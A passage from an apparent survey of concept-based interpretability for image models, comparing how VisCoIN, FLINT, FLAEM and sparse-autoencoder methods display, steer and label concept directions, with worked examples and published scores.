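| Stanford Cars | Accuracy | 75.95% | 50.02% | 79.89% |
| | Pixel error | 0.121 | 0.278 | 0.179 |
| | FID | 64.16 | 69.44 | 6.77 |

The frozen ResNet50 reached 87.71%, 80.56% and 82.28% accuracy on the three datasets, so classifying through concepts lowered VisCoIN's accuracy by at most about 2.4 percentage points. FLAEM's 52% on CUB-200 can't be compared directly with the 63% that Sarkar and colleagues published for their version without concept labels. The 52% is the accuracy of predictions made from the concepts, while the 63% is the accuracy of an ordinary classifier that runs alongside the concepts.

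FLINT has the lowest pixel error on all three datasets because its decoder is trained only to minimise that error, and squared error favours blur. Suppose that, given the decoder's input, a pixel on a striped wing is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Predicting grey (0.5) always gives a squared error of 0.25, while predicting black or white gives an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0.5. The sharp prediction looks more like a wing but has a higher average error. VisCoIN did better on CUB-200 when measured by perceptual distance, at 0.545 compared with FLINT's 0.712.

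FID has the opposite weakness. It compares whole sets of images, so a generator that returns a realistic picture of the wrong bird can still score well. In one experiment, doubling γ improved the FID on CUB-200 from 15.85 to 8.84, but the perceptual distance rose to 0.607 and the birds looked noticeably less like the originals. Reducing the number of concepts to 64 gave an even better FID of 6.3 but a worse perceptual distance of 0.624. A low FID is therefore weak evidence of viewability, which requires each reconstruction to match its own photograph.

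### Removing the relevant concepts

The faithfulness test asks whether the concepts with high relevance carry information that the classification depends on. The researchers set every concept above a relevance threshold to zero, generate a new image from the remaining activations, and run the concept classifier on it. The score is the drop in the probability of the predicted class:

faithfulness = g(x̃) − g(x̃ with relevant concepts removed),

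where g stands for the probability of that class.

In the three-concept example, a threshold of 0.2 removes only A. Concept B stays because its relevance is negative, even though its contribution is half the size of A's. If the class probability is 0.70 for the ordinary reconstruction and 0.45 for the image without A, the faithfulness is 0.25.

The table gives the median over 1,000 test images. The "random" column removes the same number of concepts as VisCoIN does, chosen at random.

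| Dataset | Threshold | VisCoIN | FLINT | FLAEM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 0.1 | 0.267 | 0.254 | 0.091 | 0.030 |
| | 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.201 | 0.151 | 0.018 |
| | 0.4 | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.107 | 0.005 |
| CUB-200 | 0.1 | 0.251 | 0.004 | under 0.001 | 0.034 |
| | 0.2 | 0.146 | 0.002 | under 0.001 | 0.007 |
| | 0.4 | 0.044 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.001 |

On CelebA-HQ, VisCoIN leads only at the lowest threshold. FLINT scores higher at 0.2 and FLAEM at 0.4, and on their project page Parekh and colleagues call the three systems similar on this dataset. VisCoIN scores much higher than the other two on CUB-200 and Stanford Cars. On Stanford Cars, at a threshold of 0.2, it scores 0.118, while FLINT and FLAEM both score below 0.001.

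The test depends on generated images, so the large gap on birds and cars does not show that the earlier systems identified the wrong concepts. On CUB-200, FLINT's concept classifier was right about only 4.5% of its own reconstructions, compared with 58% for VisCoIN. If the probability of the correct species is 0.01 before any concept is removed, it can fall by at most 0.01, so FLINT's score would be close to zero even if its relevance scores were perfect. CelebA-HQ has only two classes, so even a poor reconstruction can leave the predicted class with a probability near 0.5, which can fall much further. This may be why FLINT is competitive there. A fairer comparison would include only images whose reconstructions keep their original class.

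One training term has a large influence on VisCoIN's own score. The term with weight γ rewards reconstructions that the ResNet50 classifies like the originals. Parekh and colleagues varied it on CUB-200, with a removal threshold of 0.2:

| γ | Faithfulness | Perceptual distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.520 | 13.11 |
| 0.1 (chosen) | 0.146 | 0.545 | 15.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.607 | 8.84 |
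| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.634 | 11.54 |

Without the term, removing the relevant concepts had almost no effect, although the reconstructions looked more like the photographs than those from any other version. The generator can evidently produce a good likeness of a bird without the details that the classifier uses. Raising γ restores those details but makes the likeness worse. Parekh and colleagues suggest that a high γ may push the generator to add spurious features that the classifier responds to, so that an image gets the right class without resembling the original. A higher faithfulness score can therefore come with a less informative picture, and the researchers set γ to 0.1 to keep the reconstructions recognisable.

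The comparison with random removal is also a weak test, because VisCoIN's training keeps many concepts inactive in any one image, and setting an inactive concept to zero changes nothing. Removing random concepts that are equally active would be a stricter control. The test also removes many concepts together (about 27 per class have a relevance above 0.2), so the median drop of 0.146 is evidence that the group matters but does not confirm the picture of any one concept.

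### Can a classifier detect the change?

The consistency test covers one concept at a time. A good picture of a concept should show the same sort of change in every image, so the images with the concept turned up should be easy to tell from those with it turned off.

For each concept, the researchers select 100 images that strongly activate it, from classes where it is relevant. They generate two versions of each image, one with the concept's activation set to twice its maximum among the 100 images and the other with it set to zero. They train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from the ResNet50's activations for the generated images, and test it on pairs made from new photographs, where guessing would be right half the time.

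| Dataset | FLINT | FLAEM | VisCoIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 82.6% | 57.0% | 85.5% |
| CUB-200 | 72.6% | 55.6% | 85.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 70.0% | 54.9% | 82.7% |

Setting the activation to three times the maximum instead of twice raised VisCoIN's result on CUB-200 to 93.4%. These results show that VisCoIN's concepts usually have a repeatable effect on the generated image. Changing a concept in FLAEM had almost no detectable effect on the decoder's output. But users of FLINT and FLAEM never see that output, so the test does not measure how consistent those systems' displays are.

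An effect can be repeatable without being a single concept. If turning up one activation always added both a beard and a squint, the linear classifier could separate the images perfectly. It could also do so if the generator added a faint tint that no viewer would notice. The activations in the test also exceed those of real photographs, so the test shows what happens when the concept is exaggerated rather than what distinguishes images within the normal range.

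When Parekh and colleagues replaced StyleGAN2 with the older ProgressiveGAN on CelebA-HQ, consistency rose from 85.5% to 93.8% and faithfulness at a threshold of 0.2 rose from 0.171 to 0.37. But the concept they show as an example changes both the smile and the length of the hair, and the reconstructions were less like the original faces. They suggest that the scores may be higher because ProgressiveGAN makes stronger changes, and they prefer the version with StyleGAN2.

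Another test, on CUB-200, comes closer to what a person would see. The dataset has labels for 312 attributes, such as the colour of a particular body part. The researchers trained a network to predict these attributes, switched each concept off, then raised it to three times its maximum, and recorded which attributes became more likely. A concept's score is the share of images in which the probability of its most consistently affected attribute rose by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the average score was 64% for VisCoIN and 40% for FLINT.

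This is better evidence that the changes correspond to things people can name. But the score counts only the best of 312 attributes. A concept that makes a red throat more likely in 80% of images scores 0.8, even if it also changes the wings, the bill and the background. Counting the attributes each concept changes would show how often the pictures mix several features.

### What people have tested

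Parekh and colleagues did not run a user study of VisCoIN. They named the concepts themselves after looking at the images, and they drew red boxes around the important changes in the published examples. They left comparing the pictures with written descriptions of the same concepts to future work. Claims that VisCoIN's pictures are easier to understand are therefore based on examples and automatic measures. On CUB-200, one such measure, the FID between the display images and real photographs, was 11.71 for VisCoIN at λ = 4 and 26.55 for FLINT's optimised images. The lower FID shows that VisCoIN's displays look more natural, but it does not measure how much people learn from them.

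In a small user study of FLINT, Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc showed 20 people its pictures of ten concepts learned from simple line drawings. Each concept came with a written description, and some descriptions were deliberately false. Participants agreed with the correct descriptions 77.5% of the time and rejected the false ones 83.7% of the time. This supports FLINT's displays for drawings of apples and lions. The argument for VisCoIN is that such displays fail on detailed photographs, which the study did not cover.

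A more demanding study is possible for concepts without labels. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, asked 72 people to choose the image that best represented a concept, pick out an image that did not belong with the others, and name what a set of images had in common. In a similar test of VisCoIN's pictures, people could see a concept strengthened in three photographs and then predict what would change in a fourth. User studies can also work with generated images. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds concept layers to trained GANs and diffusion models and reports a large-scale user study of how interpretable and steerable the results are.

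### Other classifiers and generators

VisCoIN works with several other networks, though not equally well. Replacing ResNet50 with the larger ResNet101 left accuracy on CUB-200 unchanged but raised faithfulness from 0.146 to 0.202 and consistency from 85% to 94%. With a vision transformer, accuracy rose to 85.9%, but faithfulness fell to 0.081 and the reconstructions resembled the originals less. Parekh and colleagues changed little else and used only the transformer's last layer, so a design that uses more layers might do better.

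They also replaced the GAN with a variational autoencoder on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. VisCoIN had little advantage over FLINT there. Its faithfulness at a threshold of 0.2 was 0.693, compared with 0.688 for FLINT, and its consistency was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 96.2%. A better generator helps only when the images are difficult to reconstruct, and a simple decoder can already draw a recognisable boot at this size.

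VisCoIN also depends on its generator, because it cannot display a concept if the generator cannot draw the corresponding feature. For birds and cars, Parekh and colleagues had to adapt existing generators to each dataset, which took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. They did not use a diffusion model because they saw no simple way to translate concept activations into meaningful movements through its latent space.

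Later systems have tried to solve this by moving the classifier into the generator. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) puts a layer of labelled concepts in the middle of the denoising network. At each step, the network estimates which concepts are present in the noisy image, and a user can override the estimate by switching a concept on or off. A gradient-based mask confines the changes to the most relevant regions. Because people define the concepts in advance, nobody has to guess their names from the pictures, but the method cannot reveal a concept that nobody labelled.

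Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, address the choice of multiplier. They train a concept classifier directly on StyleGAN's latent vectors, using labelled medical images. They warn that a large change to a concept may also alter features correlated with it, while a small change may be hard to see. They therefore generate a series of images with gradually larger changes, mark the pixels in each that differ most from the reconstruction, and keep the pixels marked in at least five images. A feature that appears only when the concept is greatly exaggerated is less likely to be kept. VisCoIN could use the same procedure, which might show whether the beard appears as early as the squint, but it would not separate them if they always change together. Fang and colleagues support their maps with example images and do not measure how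 closely the maps match expert outlines.

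## How are directions in an existing image encoder turned into generated images?

VisCoIN can display its concepts because it learns them together with a link to a generator. CLIP and DINOv3 have no such link, and retraining them to add one would change the directions we want to see. Researchers can instead leave the encoder unchanged and train a generator to reverse it. The generator receives the encoder's activation vector for an image, often called an embedding, and learns to produce an image like the original. Researchers can then change the embedding along a concept direction and look at the new image.

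### Encode, steer, decode

In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (2026), Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues encode an image as z, choose a target concept activation a*, and move z along v by exactly the amount needed to reach it:

z* = z + (a* − v · z) v / ‖v‖²,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Take z = (2, 1) and v = (3, 4), which has length 5. The concept activation is 10. To raise it to 20, the formula adds 10/25 of v, which gives (3.2, 2.6). To lower it to 0, the formula subtracts the same amount, which gives (0.8, −0.6). The dot product with (4, −3), which is perpendicular to v, is 5 in all three cases. Because the formula corrects for the length of v, researchers can take the targets from the activations of real images instead of tuning a strength for each direction.

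Meissen and colleagues use an SAE feature's encoder to decide whether the concept is present, and they steer with its decoder direction. The formula therefore sets the dot product with the decoder direction exactly, but the feature's activation may not change by the same amount.

The last step needs a diffusion model trained to remove noise using an image's embedding as a guide, so that it can later generate an image from a steered embedding. Meissen and colleagues call their version ConceptDecoder. Training it to generate images of 256 by 256 pixels took about three and a half days on four graphics processors. Suitable decoders already exist for CLIP, because some image generators work from CLIP embeddings. The best-known design is unCLIP, which OpenAI introduced with DALL·E 2 in 2022.

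Gu and colleagues use a decoder that turns the patch vectors of DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 (Google's counterpart to CLIP) into pixels without step-by-step denoising. They change each patch vector from z to z + (γ − 1)aw, where a is the SAE feature's activation at that patch, w is the feature's direction in the SAE decoder and γ is a multiplier. If a = 3, setting γ to 0 subtracts 3w and setting it to 4 adds 9w. Adding the change to the original vector, instead of rebuilding the vector from the SAE, preserves whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

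This decoder does not take the summary token as input, so it cannot directly show a concept found in that token. Gu and colleagues instead compute how the concept's activation responds to small changes in each patch, express those responses in terms of patch-level SAE features, and steer the patches along a combination of the most influential features. For one summary-token feature, this gradually changed a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots.

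### Why use a pair?

Suppose an encoder has a direction for barred wings, and all its top-activating images show woodpeckers with red crowns. A viewer can't tell from these photographs whether the direction responds to the bars or the crown. Steering one woodpecker's embedding to a high and a low activation produces two embeddings that differ only along the direction. A good decoder turns these into two images of the same bird on the same branch, with barred wings in only one and a red crown in both. The viewer can then rule out the crown, the branch and everything else that did not change.

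However, if the bars and the crown both change, the pair alone cannot show whether the direction combines them or the decoder added the crown because it tends to generate the two together. VisCoIN's generator may have added the beard for the same reason.

Strong steering can also produce an embedding unlike that of any real image. The decoder was trained only on embeddings of real images, so its training does not determine how it should decode this one. The output might be noise, contain unrelated changes or show no effect of the steering.

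Gu and colleagues saw such a failure when they steered DINOv3's patches along the plain gradient of a summary-token feature. Once the change exceeded about 1% of the combined length of the patch vectors, the image collapsed and the feature's response weakened. When they built the directions from patch-level SAE features instead, the response kept rising until the change reached about 20%. A likely reason is that an SAE learns its directions by rebuilding real activations, so combinations of these directions stay closer to the activations the decoder was trained on.

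### Checking the decoder

A simple way to check a generated image is to pass it back through the encoder and measure the concept activation. Even without steering, the image does not preserve all of the information in the original embedding. When Meissen and colleagues re-encoded ConceptDecoder's reconstructions, the average cosine similarity to the original embedding was 0.75 for faces and 0.84 for satellite images. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how similar the embeddings of two different faces are.

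Gu and colleagues re-encoded steered images and compared them with the unsteered reconstruction. The activation of patch-level features moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases, compared with at most about half for a steering direction with no real effect. For summary-token features, which they steered through combinations of patch features, the figure was 87.0%. So in roughly a third of the patch-level interventions, the decoded image did not raise the activation of a feature that steering was meant to strengthen, or lower that of one it was meant to weaken.

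Re-encoding the generated image can show that the concept is missing, but not that the decoder has added something else. If a red crown appears along with the bars, the barring activation still rises as it should. Measuring other concept activations helps detect the addition. To find out whether the crown comes from the direction or the decoder, one could change only the crown in a real photograph and see whether the barring activation changes.

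Random directions are a useful control too. If moving the embedding the same distance in a random direction also reddens the crown, the change is weak evidence of what v represents. The direction of a different SAE feature is a stricter control, because it is more typical of how real activations vary.

With a diffusion decoder, both images in a pair should start from the same random noise. An embedding leaves out many details, such as the position of each feather, and the decoder fills them in partly according to the noise. If the noise differs, so will the details, and a viewer may mistake these differences for effects of the concept. Generating several pairs, each from its own starting noise, shows which changes recur.

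### Early experiments with CLIP

The first such pictures came with few controls. In 2024, experimenters trained an SAE on 1.4 million CLIP embeddings and turned its features into images with Kandinsky 2.2, a diffusion model that accepts such embeddings. They added each feature to the embedding of the same template image, which made the pictures easy to compare. A reviewer judged that 88% of a random sample of 200 pictures clearly showed the feature's effect.

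The result was promising, but it is weak evidence that the generated images are faithful to the features. The experimenters set each feature to 7.5 times its highest activation in the dataset, far outside the range of real images. A reviewer who knows what a feature is supposed to mean may also read that meaning into an ambiguous picture. Some features, such as those for text and fine compression artefacts, barely changed the template.

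A follow-up with a larger dataset found that about 60 features were active in a typical image, and that several of them often represented the same subject. The researchers therefore grouped features with similar directions and steered all the features in a group at once. This gave users better control over the image, but a picture of a group cannot show what each of its features contributes.

### Are interpretable features also steerable?

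Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues examined all 65,536 features of an SAE trained on a CLIP encoder and reported separate scores for how interpretable and how steerable the features are (*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, CVPR 2026).

For interpretability, they used CLIP-Dissect, which compares a feature's activations across many images with CLIP's estimates of how well each image matches each name on a list. The name whose estimates most closely follow the activations becomes the feature's label, and how closely they follow them is its score.

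To measure steerability, they took a blank white image, set the feature to a high value and passed the altered activations to LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. LLaVA described the input in one word. The score is the similarity in meaning between that word and the feature's label. The table divides the features at the average of each score.

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
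| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Of the features, 38.7% are above average for interpretability and 43.9% for steerability. If the two were unrelated, 17.0% would be above average for both, which is close to the actual 18.8%. A clear label is therefore very weak evidence that a feature can steer LLaVA. The exact shares depend on the cut-off. When Kulkarni and colleagues instead used the average steerability of CLIP's own neurons, 29% of features scored high on both.

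A repeat of the analysis used an unCLIP version of Stable Diffusion, which produces an image instead of a word. Here, steerability was the similarity between the generated image and the 16 images that activate the feature most. Only 11.9% of features scored high on both measures. This version of the score also rises when the image contains things that usually accompany the concept. For example, a generated koala can raise the score of a direction that responds only to grey fur.

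Steerability also depends on the model that receives the steered activations. For 1,329 concepts tested with both LLaVA and unCLIP, the correlation between the two steerability scores was only 0.06. The systems use different versions and layers of CLIP, which may also explain part of the low correlation. Still, the result suggests that a poor image does not necessarily mean the direction is poor, since another decoder might have displayed it well.

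Kulkarni and colleagues' own method, CB-SAE, first discards the features with the lowest combined scores, leaving about 30,000. It then adds units for concepts that a user requested but the remaining features do not cover. The new units are trained to restore the accuracy lost by discarding features, to follow CLIP's estimates of their concepts, and to keep the concepts detectable after the SAE rebuilds the activation. This last aim adds a form of re-encoding to the training without generating an image.

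With LLaVA, average steerability rose from 0.198 to 0.261 when only the selected feature was active. Much of this increase comes from dropping low-scoring features, which raises the average without improving the picture of any remaining feature. The discarded features averaged 0.144, the retained ones 0.263 and the new units 0.231. With unCLIP, steerability rose only from 0.642 to 0.659. Still, in the published examples, the new units produced cleaner images than ordinary SAE features, which often produced noise.

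### When a matching feature is a poor control

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) investigated the difference between recognising a feature and controlling an image with it. They trained SAEs on the activations of diffusion transformers. The model being steered generates the image itself, so no separate decoder is needed.

To find a feature for a phrase such as "red dress", they collected the 64 image patches that activated each feature most, taking at most one from each image. They encoded these patches with SigLIP 2 and averaged the encodings, giving more weight to stronger activations. They could choose the feature whose average was closest to the phrase in SigLIP 2's shared space for text and images. Because this might select a feature for dresses in general, they also tried subtracting the text vector for "dress" from the one for "red dress" to emphasise the colour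 more.

They added the chosen direction inside the outline of the dress at every denoising step. They kept the prompt, starting noise and all other settings the same, so any difference between the steered and unsteered images came from the intervention. They did this for 1,000 cases covering 100 target concepts, and measured how much more closely the dress matched the phrase and how much the rest of the image changed.

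The chosen features had the intended effect on average. Subtracting the text vector for the general object increased the gain for all 15 SAEs in each of three generators. With the best SAE for each generator, a single feature achieved 78% to 86% of the gain from a reference direction, which Xu and colleagues computed from the activations for the original and the desired image. However, these are best-case gains, because they chose the best steering strength for each case after seeing the results. They also used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the images.

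Edits that matched the phrase better were not reliably more precise. In one generator, the subtraction reduced changes outside the target region for 14 of the 15 SAEs, but in another it increased them for all 15. For one "red dress" feature, raising the steering strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the dress without making the dress match the phrase any better.

Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens because detecting a concept is different from writing it into the image. A feature whose patches all show red cloth may still change the background when someone turns it up.

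### How good is an automatic label?

Decoded pairs are meant to make concepts easier to name. Meissen and colleagues tested whether they help a language model name concepts in three datasets. They used DINOv3 as the encoder for SynthFace, a set of computer-rendered faces, and BigEarthNet, a set of satellite images of Europe. They used UNI2, a specialised encoder, for Hancock, a set of microscope images of head and neck cancers.

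A language model proposes a short label, such as "eyeglasses", for each SAE feature, based on images that express the feature's concept and images that do not. GPT-4.1 then receives the label with up to 200 new images, half of which activate the feature, and marks whether each image shows the labelled concept. Semantic label quality (SLQ) measures how well these marks agree with the feature's activity.

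Suppose GPT-4.1 finds eyeglasses in 80 of 100 images that activate the feature and in 30 of 100 that do not. Using eyeglasses to predict activation is then correct for 150 of the 200 images, an accuracy of 75%. The main score is F1, which is 0.76 when the active images are the ones to find and 0.74 when the inactive images are. The published results are consistent with averaging the two, which gives 0.75 in this example. Guessing would score about 0.5.

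To test the measure, Meissen and colleagues used directions for 14 known attributes of the faces. The correct names scored 88.2%, labels made with random negatives scored 85.2%, and labels made with decoded pairs scored 87.5%. It is reassuring that the correct names scored highest, but the gaps are small even though some of the labels were clearly wrong. With random negatives, the label for "red lipstick" was "Dark/Black Lipstick", and the one for "dark hair" was "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)".

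Meissen and colleagues explain how a wrong label can score well on SLQ. If a feature detects its true concept with an F1 of φ, and a wrong label overlaps with that concept to a degree c, the wrong label scores about c × φ. For example, if a feature detects grey hair with an F1 of 0.95 in a dataset where grey hair and wrinkles coincide 90% of the time, the label "wrinkles" would score about 0.86. A correct label would get the same score if its feature detected the concept with an F1 of 0.86. A wrong label can score this well because SLQ tests whether a label predicts the activation, and a confounder can predict it too.

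### The strongest examples are not always the best

Meissen and colleagues tested which positive images to use before comparing decoded pairs with other negatives. They ranked the images in which a feature was active and drew examples at random from above a chosen percentile. The table gives the average F1, in percent, of the labels GPT-4.1 produced.

| Images drawn from | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
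|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 10th percentile | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Above the 40th | 61.2 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| Above the 50th | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Above the 80th | 65.0 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| Above the 90th | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Only the strongest | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |

Strong activations helped with the faces, but moderate ones were better for tissue and satellite images. One proposed reason is that the strongest examples in real data are often outliers, while the computer-rendered faces contain few. For example, a feature for hypochromasia, or weak staining of the tissue, may respond most strongly to an empty slide, which is misleading because it has very little stain but no tissue. The strongest images also tend to be less varied, which makes it harder to identify what they share with the rest.

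Increasing the number of example images from one to 24 raised the score on all three datasets, from 48.2% to 60.9% for faces, from 64.3% to 68.1% for tissue and from 63.4% to 69.7% for satellite images.

### Do decoded pairs produce better labels?

Meissen and colleagues then compared five options for negatives: no negatives, random images with low activation, real images with embeddings close to a steered embedding, real images with activations close to those of the steered embedding across all the SAE features, and decoded pairs. For the faces, they repeated the comparison with labels written by Qwen3-VL, a smaller model with open weights. GPT-4.1 scored all the labels.

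| Negatives | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest by SAE features | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Nearest by embedding | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Decoded pairs | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Decoded pairs did best only on faces, and only when GPT-4.1 compared the images. Their lead was 1.3 percentage points. Meissen and colleagues calculate that the smallest detectable difference for faces is 0.6 points, but that threshold accounts only for the randomness in choosing the test images. With Qwen3-VL, random negatives were 2.2 points better, so even on the most favourable dataset the result depends on which language model compares the images. On tissue and satellite images, decoded pairs did worse than using no negatives.

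The nearest real images did badly in every test. The image closest to a woodpecker's embedding with the barring removed should show a similar bird without bars, but the dataset may not contain one. Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images differing only in the concept are rare. Their search also covers the whole dataset, so the nearest "negative" may still have barred wings.

They attribute the mixed results for decoded pairs to the type of concept. Glasses and hats can be removed while the rest of the face stays the same, so there is an obvious picture of the face without them. "Open water" may fill an entire satellite image, and removing it means replacing it with something else, such as forest, farmland or a town. The concept does not determine which. If the decoder produces farmland, the pair shows a contrast between water and fields, and a language model could reasonably label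 the concept "no agriculture". A random set of negatives would include forests, towns and fields, whose common feature is the absence of water.

Decoded pairs seem to work when something recognisable remains after the concept is removed, even if the concept affects most of the image. On the faces, they led to labels with an F1 of 0.95 for "Nighttime outdoor lighting" and 0.89 for a warm colour cast. Lighting can change while the person stays the same, so the pair still has a clear meaning.

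The quality of the decoder could also explain part of the difference between datasets. Both images in a decoded pair are synthetic, whereas the other methods use real positives, so a flaw in the decoder affects both images given to the language model. The tissue images came from a different decoder, PixCell-256. Re-encoding preserved the embeddings better for satellite images than for faces, so poor reconstruction is a less likely explanation for the satellite results. But that test did not involve steering, and a decoder that reconstructs real scenes well may still fail to remove the water from one.

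On the faces, decoded pairs and random negatives often succeeded on different features. Of the 512 features, 54 scored above 0.75 only with decoded pairs and 60 only with random negatives. Taking the better score for each feature raised the average to 72.1%. Some of this increase would occur even if the methods were equally good, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. More than half of the features (281) scored below 0.75 with both methods.

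### Adding interventions to real images

Decoded pairs may be more useful alongside real images than in place of them. Gu and colleagues gave a language model examples of a feature and asked which of two similar photographs would activate the feature more. They tested two encoders on each of four datasets. When the language model already had real images with high and low activations, adding decoded images with the feature reduced and increased improved its accuracy in seven of the eight settings, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. In the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Adding the real low-activation images to the high-activation ones had helped more, raising accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points.

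A vision-language model can also describe steered activations in words, without first generating an image. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (March 2026), Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues steered a feature in the model's image encoder while it processed a blank white image, then asked the model what it saw. They tested the descriptions by generating images from them and checking whether those images activated the feature more than random photographs did.

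For the image encoder of Google's Gemma 3, a generated image had the higher activation 67.5% of the time with descriptions from steering alone, 79.1% with descriptions based on top-activating images and heat maps, and 83.8% when these images were combined with steering. Descriptions made by steering along random vectors of the same length, or along the directions of other features, did much worse, so the result depends on the particular direction and not just on the prompt.

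Steering can also correct a bias in the top images. One feature responded to branches, but its top images showed birds perching on them, and the description based on those images began with the bird. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which steering and top images with heat maps differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active regions. For 125 of these features, steering led to a description of a background, while the top images with heat maps led to a description of an animal. Because the features were chosen for their large differences, they do not show how common the bias is across all features. Adding steering to the top images reduced the number only to 116, which suggests that a language model shown both a bird and a steered "branch" feature still tends to describe the bird.

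## Do different pictures of the same direction agree?

The feature that responds to branches, while its top-activating images mostly show birds, is one case where two views of the same direction suggest different names. Three different errors could lie behind a misleading picture:

- The direction does not match its name. For example, a direction labelled "car" responds to roads.
- The picture does not match the direction. The direction responds only to cars, but a generator adds the road.
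- The direction does not affect the output. It detects cars accurately, but later layers never use it.

A picture of a car on a road is compatible with all three, so telling them apart takes more than one picture.

### One concept, three kinds of picture

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues made top-activating images, optimised images and heat maps for the same directions in ResNet50. They compared directions from an ordinary classifier with segmentation-trained ones, which learn to make the heat map match the concept's outline. For "car", the pictures looked like this:

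| Picture | Classifier-trained direction | Segmentation-trained direction |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating images | Street scenes with cars, roads, vegetation and buildings | Shiny car parts |
| Optimised image | Car features with road and vegetation | Car features with less road |
| Heat maps | Wheels and stretches of road | Bodywork, more evenly |

All three kinds of picture link the classifier-trained direction to roads. This agreement is useful because the methods have different weaknesses. Most cars are on roads, so roads would appear in the top images even if they had no effect on the activation. An optimised image starts from noise, so a road is unlikely to appear in it unless roads raise the activation. Other concepts followed the same pattern, with more water around the optimised boats and more grass or hay around the horses.

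The pictures disagree about buildings, which stand out only in the top images, perhaps because buildings tend to line roads. The segmentation-trained direction has an even heat map partly because its training rewarded almost the same map for matching the car's outline, so the other two pictures are better evidence for that direction.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found top-activating images the least useful of the three for spotting unwanted features. This may be because they ranked only the 100 test photographs that contained the concept, so an empty road could never appear among the top images for "car". They found that roads and buildings were prominent in the car-free photographs that the classifier had wrongly accepted.

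### A "horse" direction trained without horses

Those wrongly accepted photographs came from an experiment on what classifiers learn. For "horse", the researchers trained a classifier on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without. They ran it on more photographs without horses until it had wrongly classified 50 of them as containing horses. They then trained a second classifier to tell these false positives from ordinary photographs without horses. They tested both classifiers on detecting horses in new photographs, although none of the second classifier's training photographs contained a horse.

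Over 148 concepts, the first classifier was right 81% of the time on average and the second 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The two directions for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. The most similar pair of directions for different concepts, "countertop" and "toilet", had a similarity of only 0.54.

A classifier can be accurate without detecting the concept if it detects something else that predicts it. Suppose 90% of photographs with horses contain grass, and 20% of those without horses do. A classifier that detects only grass would correctly label 90% of the first group and 80% of the second, or 85% overall if the groups are the same size. Testing it on new photographs from the same source would not reveal the mistake, because grass accompanies horses in those too.

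The experiment is less conclusive about how much of each direction is wrong. The researchers chose the false positives by their score on the first direction, so that direction already separates them perfectly from the ordinary photographs. The second classifier could therefore separate the two groups with a direction close to the first, so the two directions were likely to be somewhat similar whatever the first classifier had learned.

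Some of the shared features are relevant. The false positives for "dog" suggested that features of living animals mattered. Being an animal is part of being a dog, unlike standing on grass, but "dog" would still be a poor name for an animal detector.

### Removing the shared part

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to clean a direction v by subtracting the part it shares with its false-positive direction f. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the result is

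v − (v · f) f.

At the average cosine of 0.62, we can choose axes so that f = (1, 0) and v ≈ (0.62, 0.78). Subtracting 0.62 × (1, 0) from v leaves the cleaned direction (0, 0.78), which the researchers can rescale from length √(1 − 0.62²) ≈ 0.78 to length 1. For "car", the optimised image of the cleaned direction showed much less road and vegetation. Most other concepts also gave clearer pictures, but the researchers judged this by eye and left the cleaned directions out of their numerical comparison.

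The subtraction assumes that everything in f is unwanted. If the false positives for "horse" include cows, removing f may also remove fur and hooves. The subtraction also assumes that one direction is enough to describe the unwanted features. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest subtracting several directions, but note that retraining with the false positives as extra negative examples might work better.

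Evidence from a related method suggests that removing one direction may not be enough to remove a concept. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier for blond hair that relied on whether the person was male. Deleting the "male" direction from the activations and retraining the classifier cut its error, averaged over groups, by 23%, while retraining it on generated images that changed the unwanted feature cut the error by 71%. They attribute the difference to the model spreading a concept over several redundant directions.

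*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts the directions of correlated concepts, such as "beard" and "necktie", to make them perpendicular while keeping each one aimed at its own concept. This should help with overlaps between those concepts, but a "necktie" direction that is perpendicular to "beard" could still respond to something else, such as shirt collars.

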